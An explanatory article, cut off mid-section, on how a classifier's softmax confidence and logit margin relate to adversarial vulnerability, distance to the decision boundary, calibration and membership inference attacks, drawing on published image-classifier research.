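# Prediction confidence as a signal of adversarial vulnerability and training-data membership in machine learning models

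## What are prediction confidence, adversarial vulnerability and membership inference?

Prediction confidence is the probability that a machine-learning classifier assigns to a class, usually the class it predicts. An image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" with confidence 0.98 assigns 98% probability to that class and 2% to all the others combined. The model computes this number for every prediction, so reading it takes almost no extra computation, and researchers in two fields of machine-learning security have studied it as a possible source of information about a model's weaknesses. Research on adversarial vulnerability examines how small a change to an input can change the predicted class. Membership inference research examines whether an outsider who can query a model can tell that a particular example was in its training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital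 trains a model on the records of patients with one disease, anyone who shows that a person's record was included has probably learned that person's diagnosis, as Hu, Salcic and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021).

Much of the evidence in both fields comes from image classifiers trained on a few public collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

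### From class scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes first computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes have logits (3, 1, 0), their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling every logit, to (6, 2, 0), raises the top probability to about 0.98 but doesn't change the predicted class, because the same logit is still the largest.

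The top probability, 0.84 here, is called the maximum confidence, or predicted-class confidence. True-class confidence is the probability on the correct label, whatever the model predicts. If the photograph belongs to the second class, the maximum confidence is still 0.84 but the true-class confidence is 0.11. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true-class probability (all logarithms here are natural). If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.17 at the original logits and 0.02 at the doubled ones. So a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about them. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) offered this as part of the reason why large networks end up too confident in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

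Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. In the example, doubling the logits lowers the entropy from 0.52 to 0.11. A peaked output has nearly all its probability on one class, and therefore low entropy. The logit margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, which is 2 in the original example and 4 after doubling.

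Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class. Doubling the logits is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5. Label smoothing is applied during training. It lowers the target for the true class slightly below 1 and raises the targets for the other classes slightly above 0, so making the logits more extreme eventually stops reducing the loss.

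Nothing so far guarantees that a confidence of 0.84 means being right 84% of the time. Agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct predictions is calibration, and confidence above that rate is overconfidence. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into bins by their confidence, takes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

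ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, so their accuracy is 0.85. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 are right, so their accuracy is 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6%. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-100. Fitting a single temperature on held-out data reduced it to 1.3% without changing the accuracy.

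Because ECE uses absolute differences, a high ECE alone is not evidence of overconfidence; the model may instead be underconfident. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of models built to withstand adversarial attack, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that such models tended to be markedly underconfident.

### Changing the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that the model misclassifies it. The limit is needed because unlimited changes could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The most common rule caps the change to each value in the image. Image files usually store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly receive these values on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range, so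 a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The attacker can change every value at once, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, reasoning that changes this small should not alter the correct label.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the conventional limit of 8/255 allows unrealistically strong attacks, since even simple detectors catch the altered images almost every time. This is a fair objection about whether such attacks would go unnoticed in practice. It matters less for comparing confidence with vulnerability, where the limit mainly serves as a common standard, but any claim of vulnerability still depends on the limit used.

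The input margin removes the dependence on a chosen limit. It is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, in other words the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, write it as

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : the predicted class at x + δ differs from the one at x }

and count an input as non-robust at a limit ε if d(x) ≤ ε. Under the cap on individual values, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any one of them. The input margin and the logit margin are easy to confuse. The input margin is a distance between images, measured in pixel values, and the logit margin is a difference between two scores at a single image. A decision boundary is sharp where confidence moves from one class to another over a short distance in input space, and how the two margins relate depends a good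 deal on that.

Researchers generally can't compute a deep network's exact input margin, so they run attacks instead. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit, and repeats. A successful attack proves that the boundary is at least that close, but a failed attack proves much less, because the boundary may be near and the gradients uninformative. Robustness that is only apparent for this reason is called gradient masking. Because attacks can fail in this way, the robust accuracy that papers report (the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under attack) is an upper bound on the real figure. Croce and colleagues estimate it with AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the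 inputs that survived the previous ones. They exclude several kinds of model on which gradient attacks tend to fail for reasons other than robustness.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over the model's parameters: the average over examples of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

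The inner layer searches for the worst permitted change to each example, and the outer layer fits the model to those worst cases. Researchers call a model trained this way robust, but many inputs remain vulnerable to attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks, and the leading CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues listed from March 2021 reached about 67%. It is therefore useful to ask which inputs are still vulnerable.

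### Guessing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt to guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker also receives the example's correct label, may query the model and the data source, and has to guess which kind of example it is. Nobody alters the example, so the attacker's only evidence is how the model responds to it.

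Attackers differ in how much of the model's response they can see. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and internal computations, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the output. Hu and colleagues describe outputs ranging from confidence scores for every class to only the predicted label. Most membership studies assume black-box access, whereas Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model completely. Because the two fields make different assumptions about access, a result from one should not be applied to the other without checking what the attacker could see.

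Almost every membership inference attack computes a score for each example and labels those above a threshold as members of the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it labels as members. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack's advantage as TPR minus FPR. Random guessing has an advantage of 0. When an example is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the advantage equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

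Lowering the threshold correctly identifies more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member (0.5 for a useless score, 1 for a perfect one). Robustness researchers also use AUROC, to measure how well a score separates predictions an attacker can change from those an attacker can't.

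An average of this kind can mislead when the concern is privacy. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right about any given person with probability 50.05%. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first does real harm to anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend measuring TPR at low FPR, which is the share of members an attack identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, one non-member in a thousand. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that this was still the usual measure four years later. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged examples that really are members. Unlike TPR and FPR, it depends on how common members are among the examples tested, so it can be low even when both rates look good.

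Differential privacy limits membership inference by guaranteeing that changing any single training example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, for a chosen ε. Yeom and colleagues proved that no membership attack on such a model can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1 and reaches 1, the largest advantage any attack can have, when ε is about 0.69. For larger ε, this theorem gives no protection.

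### The number that both fields read

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) observed in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that researchers had mostly studied adversarial vulnerability and membership inference separately. But a few lines of algebra show that the quantities involved are almost the same.

Membership researchers often work with the log-odds of the true class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the true-class confidence. Carlini and colleagues use this form in LiRA, their likelihood-ratio attack, because confidences crowd together near 0 and 1 while their log-odds spread out into something close to a bell curve. Write zₜ for the logit of the true class. In the softmax formula p and 1 − p have the same denominator, which cancels, and what remains is

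log(p / (1 − p)) = zₜ − log S

where S is the sum of exp(zⱼ) over the K − 1 other classes. Let m be the largest logit among those other classes. One of the terms in S is exp(m), so S is at least exp(m). None of the K − 1 terms is larger than exp(m), so S is at most (K − 1) × exp(m). Taking logarithms and substituting gives

(zₜ − m) − log(K − 1) ≤ log(p / (1 − p)) ≤ zₜ − m

The true-class logit margin, zₜ − m, is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If the logits are (3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the margin is 2 and log(K − 1) is 0.69, so the log-odds must lie between 1.31 and 2, and their actual value is 1.69.

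Membership inference researchers have used the logit margin and the log-odds interchangeably. Carlini and colleagues found that the margin worked about as well as the log-odds in their attack and recommended it whenever the logits are available. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin as its test statistic. In robustness research, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack maximises a loss built from differences between logits. Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin as a stand-in for the input margin, which works to the extent that a model has what they call margin consistency, meaning that both margins rank inputs in the same order.

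The margin and the log-odds can differ by up to log(K − 1), which is zero for two classes, 2.2 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. The difference is larger when more classes score close to the strongest rival. On ImageNet, a true-class margin of 7 is compatible with any confidence from about 0.52, when all 999 rivals are tied, to 0.999, when there is only one serious rival. Ranking by confidence instead of margin can therefore reverse the order of two ImageNet photographs.

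The two fields also measure the margin from different classes. Work on detecting vulnerable inputs uses the predicted class, because a system in use does not know the right answer. Membership attacks use the true class, which the attacker is given in the membership inference game. The two margins are equal when the model is right and have opposite signs when it is wrong. If the correct class in the example is the second, the predicted-class margin is still 2, while the true-class margin is 1 − 3 = −2. The image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues attacked got every training example right, so the two margins differed only on unseen images, where the models were wrong about 10% of the time for CIFAR-10, 35% for ImageNet and 40% for CIFAR-100. An image with a confidently wrong prediction looks safe by its predicted-class margin, but by its true-class margin it is probably a non-member.

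### Three claims about confidence

The phrase "confidence reveals vulnerability" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The claim that confidence signals adversarial vulnerability can be a comparison between inputs to the same model. For example, a photograph with a logit margin of 0.3 would be easier to push across the decision boundary than one with a margin of 5. To test this, a researcher ranks many inputs by confidence and compares the ranking with their measured input margins, or with which inputs were successfully attacked.

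A claim about average confidence compares whole models, for example that a classifier averaging 0.95 is easier to attack than one averaging 0.75. Testing such a claim requires many models, or one training recipe with the confidence varied. Some ways of varying confidence, such as changing the temperature, change very little else. A new temperature can shift the average a lot without changing any predicted class or the order of the inputs by logit margin.

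Membership inference depends mostly on how much a model's confidence differs between training data (members) and new data (non-members). If one model has an average true-class confidence of 0.98 on members and 0.97 on non-members, and another has 0.75 and 0.60, an attacker who labels every example above some confidence threshold a member will usually do better against the second model, because its gap is much wider. A common measure of the gap is the loss ratio, the average loss on test data divided by the average loss on training data, which is close to 1 when the two losses are similar. A model can therefore be highly confident on all data and still reveal little about membership to such an attacker. Lowering its confidence by the same amount on members and non-members would not change the gap.

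## What does confidence say about the distance to the decision boundary?

An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on both the prediction's confidence and how fast the class scores change as the input changes. A short formula gives the exact distance for a linear classifier, where that rate is constant, but the same reasoning gives only a lower bound for a deep network, where the rate varies with the input.

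### The exact distance for a linear classifier

Consider a classifier with two classes whose logit difference is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier predicts the first class when s is positive and the second when s is negative, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0. The softmax confidence in the first class is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), so s is the log-odds of that class.

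Suppose s(x) is positive and an attacker adds a change δ. The score becomes s(x) + w·δ, and the attacker reaches the boundary when w·δ equals −s(x). If each input value may move by at most ε, the most effective change lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each value then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and together they take off ε × Σ|wᵢ|. No other change within the limit takes off more. The boundary is therefore at the distance where this total equals s(x):

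d(x) = s(x) / Σ|wᵢ|

The denominator depends on how one measures the size of a change. For Euclidean distance, it is the Euclidean length of w. In general, it is the dual norm of w, the most that a change of size 1 can move the score.

Confidence depends only on s(x), whereas distance depends on the ratio of s(x) to the sum of the weights' sizes. If s(x) is 2, the confidence is 0.88. Multiplying all the weights and the constant b by 5 raises the score to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. But the sum of the weights' sizes is also five times larger, so d(x) stays the same, and the boundary doesn't move because 5s is zero exactly where s is zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect.

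A logit margin of 5 therefore need not mean the same thing in one model as in another. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for making language and vision-language models more robust, treats a correct prediction as fragile if its margin is below a cutoff. Because raw margins vary across models and tasks, it sets the cutoff at a chosen percentile of the margins in each setting instead of at a fixed number.

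A very confident prediction can also be close to the boundary. Take an image with 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on each value, and a score of 10. The confidence is again 99.995%. The sizes of the weights add up to 307.2, so the distance is 10 / 307.2, or about 0.033. That is 8.3/255, only just outside the usual attack limit of 8/255. (Values already close to 0 or 1 can't move the full distance, so a real image may need a somewhat larger change.)

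Each value lowers the score by only about 0.003, but the attacker changes all 3,072 values so that their effects add up. If every value moved by the same 8.3/255 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel. The score would typically change by about 0.18, and the confidence would still be about 99.995%. If the weights were 0.01 and the score were still 10, the confidence would be the same, but the boundary would be ten times as far away, at 83/255.

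When there are more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted one. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the distance for a linear classifier as the smallest value, over all rivals j, of

(score of predicted class − score of j) / dual norm of (weights of predicted class − weights of j)

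The nearest decision boundary is not always the one with the runner-up class. If the runner-up's logit is 2 below the top class's and the difference between their weight vectors has a dual norm of 20, the boundary between them is at a distance of 2/20 = 0.1. A third class whose logit is 3 below the top class's, with a dual norm of 60, has a closer boundary, at 3/60 = 0.05. The logit margin doesn't reflect this closer boundary because it is calculated only from the top class and the runner-up.

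### A lower limit for deep networks

Near a given image, the logits of a deep network can change only at a limited rate, even though they are not weighted sums of the pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko used this to derive a robustness guarantee for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with the input. Let g(x) be the predicted class's logit minus the logit of one rival class. To make the classifier predict the rival, an attacker has to reduce g(x) to 0.

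At each point on the straight line from x to the altered image x + δ, the gradient of g lists how strongly the gap responds to each pixel value. It plays the same role as w in the linear case, but it can vary from point to point. Per unit of distance, the gap can't fall faster than the dual norm of the gradient at that point. The local Lipschitz constant of the gap, L, is the largest value of this dual norm within a distance R of x. If δ is no larger than R, the gap can fall by at most L times the size of δ along the line. Within that limit, an attacker needs a change of at least g(x) / L to remove the whole gap.

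Taking the largest L over all the rivals gives a statement about the logit margin:

d(x) ≥ min( R, logit margin / L )

The radius R appears because L applies only within that radius. A larger R allows the guarantee to cover a greater distance, but L stays the same or increases as R grows, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the best guarantee.

Suppose an image has a logit margin of 5. If L is 100 within a suitable radius, the input margin is at least 0.05, or about 13/255, so no attack limited to 8/255 can succeed. If L is 1,000, the guarantee shrinks to about 1.3/255, and an attack at 8/255 might succeed. The confidence is the same in both cases. Changing the temperature changes the confidence but not the guarantee, because it scales the margin and L by the same factor.

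Some versions of the bound use the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits instead of the constant of the gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, then divides by an additional factor, √2 for Euclidean distance, because a change can lower the top logit and raise the runner-up at once. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) derives the same factor without any assumption about the classifier. If a change flips the prediction, the original logit margin was at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the shift in the logits. The Lipschitz constant is needed only to convert that shift into a distance between images.

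L is hard to find in practice. Computing it exactly for a deep network is NP-hard, as Ngnawé and colleagues note, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. A quicker alternative is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, but Brau and colleagues warn that the product is typically far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer stretches its first input by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together stretch any input by at most 10. In a network of 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is over a million.

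Hein and Andriushchenko compared guarantees based on a local L with those based on a global L, using networks with a single hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits). The local guarantees were better in every comparison, by up to eight times. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that a global L would be too coarse to be useful for deeper networks.

A small guaranteed distance is therefore weak evidence that the boundary is near, since it may only mean that the estimate of L is poor. One way to avoid this problem is to build networks from layers whose constants cannot exceed 1. Brau and colleagues also describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed so that the score changes at a rate of exactly 1 as the input moves directly towards or away from the boundary, making the score equal to the distance. Even then, the score guarantees only that the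 prediction is stable. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, it will make the same wrong prediction for every image within that distance.

### Why a small L does not put inputs in the right order

Finding the most vulnerable inputs requires only margin consistency, not exact distances. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a small L doesn't ensure margin consistency, because L sets an upper limit on how fast the margin can fall but no lower limit.

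An image with a smaller logit margin, and hence lower confidence if there are two classes, can be farther from the decision boundary. For example, in a network with L = 1, one image might have a logit margin of 0.9 that falls at the maximum rate of 1 on the way to the boundary, so the boundary is 0.9 away. Another might have a logit margin of 0.5 that falls at a rate of only 0.1, so its boundary is 5 away, more than five times as far. Both images satisfy the bound, since neither is closer to the boundary than its logit margin divided by L.

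To compare the images safely, one would also need a minimum rate. If every image has some path to the boundary along which the margin falls at a rate of at least ℓ, then

logit margin / L ≤ d(x) ≤ logit margin / ℓ

An image is then certain to be further from the boundary than another if its logit margin is more than L/ℓ times as large. With L = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, a margin of 5 guarantees a greater distance than a margin of 2, but not than a margin of 3. When L and ℓ are equal, ranking images by margin always ranks them correctly by distance.

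Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would bring real networks close to that case. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear and acts on features that the earlier layers compute from the image. The linear formula is therefore exact in this feature space, where the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the boundary if the differences between the weights of any two classes all have the same dual norm. If the earlier layers also preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary, the logit margin will rank images by their input margins. This is a hypothesis about why the two margins correlate strongly in most of the robust models they tested, and the Lipschitz bound does not guarantee it.

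### Sharp boundaries can be near or far

A natural measure of a boundary's sharpness is the slope of confidence, per unit of distance, at the point where two classes tie. In the linear classifier with two classes, the slope of the confidence p is p(1 − p) times the dual norm of the weights. At the boundary p is 0.5, so the sharpness is a quarter of the dual norm. Substituting this into the distance formula gives

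log-odds = 4 × sharpness × distance

High confidence can thus come from a distant boundary, a sharp one, or both. The four combinations below use distances of 0.02 and 0.2 (about 5/255 and 51/255).

| Distance to boundary | Sharpness | Log-odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (near) | 5 (gentle) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 (near) | 50 (sharp) | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 (far) | 5 (gentle) | 4 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 (far) | 50 (sharp) | 40 | almost exactly 1 |

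The two middle rows have the same confidence, although one prediction is ten times easier to change than the other. This can't happen within a single two-class linear classifier, where confidence depends on distance from the boundary in the same way for every input, so ranking inputs by confidence also ranks them by distance. It can happen between two models, or between two regions of the same deep network's input space.

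In a deep network, the slope at the boundary may also differ greatly from the slope on the way there. The distance equals the logit margin divided by its average rate of fall along the whole shortest path, so the slope at the boundary alone doesn't determine it. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Suppose the logit margin stays at 10 for a distance of 0.1 and then drops to 0 over the next 0.001. The slope in the transition is 10,000, so a guarantee based on the global L would be 0.001. A local calculation with R = 0.1 gives a slope of zero and guarantees 0.1, close to the true distance of 0.101. The boundary is extremely sharp, but it is about 26/255 away, well beyond the usual attack limit.

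Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, studied a related property. They draw a line from a training image to an adversarial version of it and measure the length of the part where the difference between the two classes' probabilities lies between two chosen values, usually 0 and 0.75. The boundary thickness is the average of this length over many such lines. With two classes and these values, the measured part is where confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.875. In a linear classifier its length is 1.95 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, so multiplying the weights by 5 makes the boundary five times thinner without moving it. Thickness is in effect an inverse of sharpness, taken over a range of confidence instead of at a single point. It equals the input margin only when the line ends at the nearest boundary point and the chosen values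 are 0 and 1, so that the whole line counts.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless found that networks with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy. They compared networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and other settings. The measured input margins did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones, but this is limited evidence against the input margin. The smallest margin in a dataset was almost zero for every network, because some images always lie next to a boundary, and Yang and colleagues could only approximate the average margin by following the direction of an attack.

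Their results also show that a boundary can be thicker and still be close to most images. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training, but the network classified only 2.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 8/255. Adding random noise to the blends thickened the boundary further and raised accuracy under the attack to 11.7%. The ordering fits their account, although both networks still misclassified most images.

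### Curvature

Two images can have the same confidence and the same slope and still lie at different distances from the boundary, because the slope may change along the way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, analysed this for two classes by approximating the loss around an image with a quadratic function. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the prediction changes, G the Euclidean length of the loss gradient at the image, and ν the greatest upward curvature of the loss in any direction. Under that approximation, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is at least

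(G / ν) × ( √(1 + 2νc / G²) − 1 )

and it equals this value when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. For a prediction with a confidence of 0.98, the loss is 0.02 and has to rise to log 2, or 0.69, so c is 0.67. Set G to 1. With almost no curvature the distance is 0.67. With a curvature of 10 it is 0.28, and with a curvature of 100 it is 0.11. The loss climbs more and more steeply as the image moves, and it reaches the threshold sooner than the initial slope suggested.

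Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes on adversarial examples. The curvature around test images fell sharply, and accuracy under a 20-step attack at 4/255 rose from 0.2% to 56.9%. The fall in curvature might have been only a by-product of adversarial training, so they also trained a network with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for an adversarially trained network of the same design and 0.0% for a normally trained one. Lower curvature therefore seems to explain a large part of the benefit of adversarial training, though not all of it.

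The same experiment suggests that linear approximation works better for robust models. A one-step attack, which assumes that the slope at the image stays constant, left the normal network with 38.0% accuracy, while a 20-step attack left it with 0.2%. After the additional training, accuracy was 61.0% after one step and 56.9% after 20, so one step lowered accuracy nearly as much as 20.

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, but its loss is curved because of the softmax and the logarithm. This curvature matters most for confident predictions. At a score of 10, the gradient of the loss is only 0.000045 times the weights, and extending that slope in a straight line would overestimate the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 1,500. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking instead of real robustness.

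### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, are confident about inputs unlike anything they have seen. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

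The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left a region can't enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has the form α × (vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for class k. The logit of the class with the largest vₖ·x exceeds every other logit by an amount that grows linearly with α, so the softmax confidence approaches 1.

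The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. It applies to almost every direction, except those where two classes tie exactly. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their logits grows by 0.2 for each unit of α. Ignoring the constants, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. With a temperature of 5, the confidence would still reach 0.99995, but at α = 250.

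For these distant inputs, the distance to the nearest boundary usually grows along with the confidence, because far from the origin the constant terms become negligible and the regions assigned to each class widen like wedges. A prediction can therefore be confident and hard to change even when no training data lies near the input, which is one reason not to treat high confidence alone as proof of membership.

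The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their values have to stay between 0 and 1 and so they can't move arbitrarily far. Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains. They multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1, which takes most values outside the permitted range. After they forced the values back into the range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images.

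They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the worst nearby variants an attack could find. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of such overconfident predictions to 3.4%, while test error stayed about the same. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose to 45.3 but remained finite, as the theorem requires. By contrast, the confidence of radial basis function networks approaches 1/K for each of the K classes far from the data, because their scores fade to zero with distance from the training examples.

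## Does confidence show which inputs an attacker can change?

An attacker working within the usual limits can change almost every prediction of an ordinary classifier, meaning one trained on unaltered images. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, trained such networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) and attacked them with 50 gradient steps at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.00% on all three collections. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that a 20-step attack changed 98% of the predictions of four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at 4/255, and 100% at 8/255. At these limits, ordinary networks have almost no robust inputs for a confidence score to separate from vulnerable ones.

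### Confidence and distance in ordinary networks

The vulnerable images still lie at different distances from the decision boundary, and confidence gives some information about those distances. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on each test image, which searches for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that alters the prediction. They then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups.

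Average confidence and accuracy both rose from the most easily attacked group of images to the least. But confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack. Confidence therefore falls less than accuracy as images get closer to the boundary. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggested that this might be due to the larger training set and less overfitting. Predictions for the easily attacked images also varied the most between independently trained copies of the same network.

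These are averages over groups of a thousand or more images, so many individual images could break the pattern. They also come only from test images. Qin and colleagues found that an ordinary network's confidence is close to 100% on almost all training images, so they couldn't use it to rank those images and had to attack them instead.

They used that ranking during training, applying more label smoothing to groups of images on which the network was more overconfident. This lowered the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.49% to 0.64%. The same procedure without grouping by distance lowered it only to 1.23%, so the distances accounted for part of the improvement. Grouping helped less on CIFAR-100, where the error was 2.27% with grouping and 2.65% without.

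### Margin consistency

The question matters in practice for adversarially trained models, because an attack at 8/255 changes only some of their predictions. Running an attack on every new input to find the vulnerable ones would be slow, so Ngnawé and colleagues asked whether the logit margin, which the model already produces, could identify them instead.

They call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

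d(x₁) ≤ d(x₂) if and only if m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂)

where d is the input margin and m is the logit margin, so that both margins rank the inputs in the same order. The definition says nothing about the size of either margin, so a model can be margin-consistent and still have every input close to a boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a detector can use the logit margin to separate non-robust inputs from robust ones perfectly at every attack limit ε if and only if the model is margin-consistent. For each ε, there is then a cutoff λ such that the non-robust inputs are exactly those with a logit margin of at most λ.

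The first half of the proof constructs the cutoff, λ. For any finite set of inputs, λ is the logit margin of the non-robust input farthest from the boundary. Every other non-robust input is at most as far away, so by margin consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust input is farther away, so its logit margin is larger than λ.

For the other half, suppose two images are in the wrong order. Image A has a logit margin of 2 and is 10/255 from the boundary, while image B has a logit margin of 3 and is 5/255 away. At a limit of 8/255, A is robust and B is non-robust. A cutoff must be at least 3 to flag B, but it would then also flag A, so no cutoff classifies both correctly. The same argument works for any pair in the wrong order, with ε set to the smaller distance.

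The theorem requires perfect separation at every limit, which a detector for one limit doesn't need. If two images are 2/255 and 5/255 from the boundary, ranking them in the wrong order doesn't affect detection at a limit of 8/255, because both are vulnerable. A model can therefore fall somewhat short of margin consistency and still allow good detection at a particular limit. The theorem also doesn't give the value of λ, so someone has to find it by attacking a sample of images.

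### Measurements on robust models

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 robust models for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They estimated input margins by running the FAB attack, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, on all 10,000 test images. They set no limit on how much the attack could change an image, so it could continue until it crossed the boundary.

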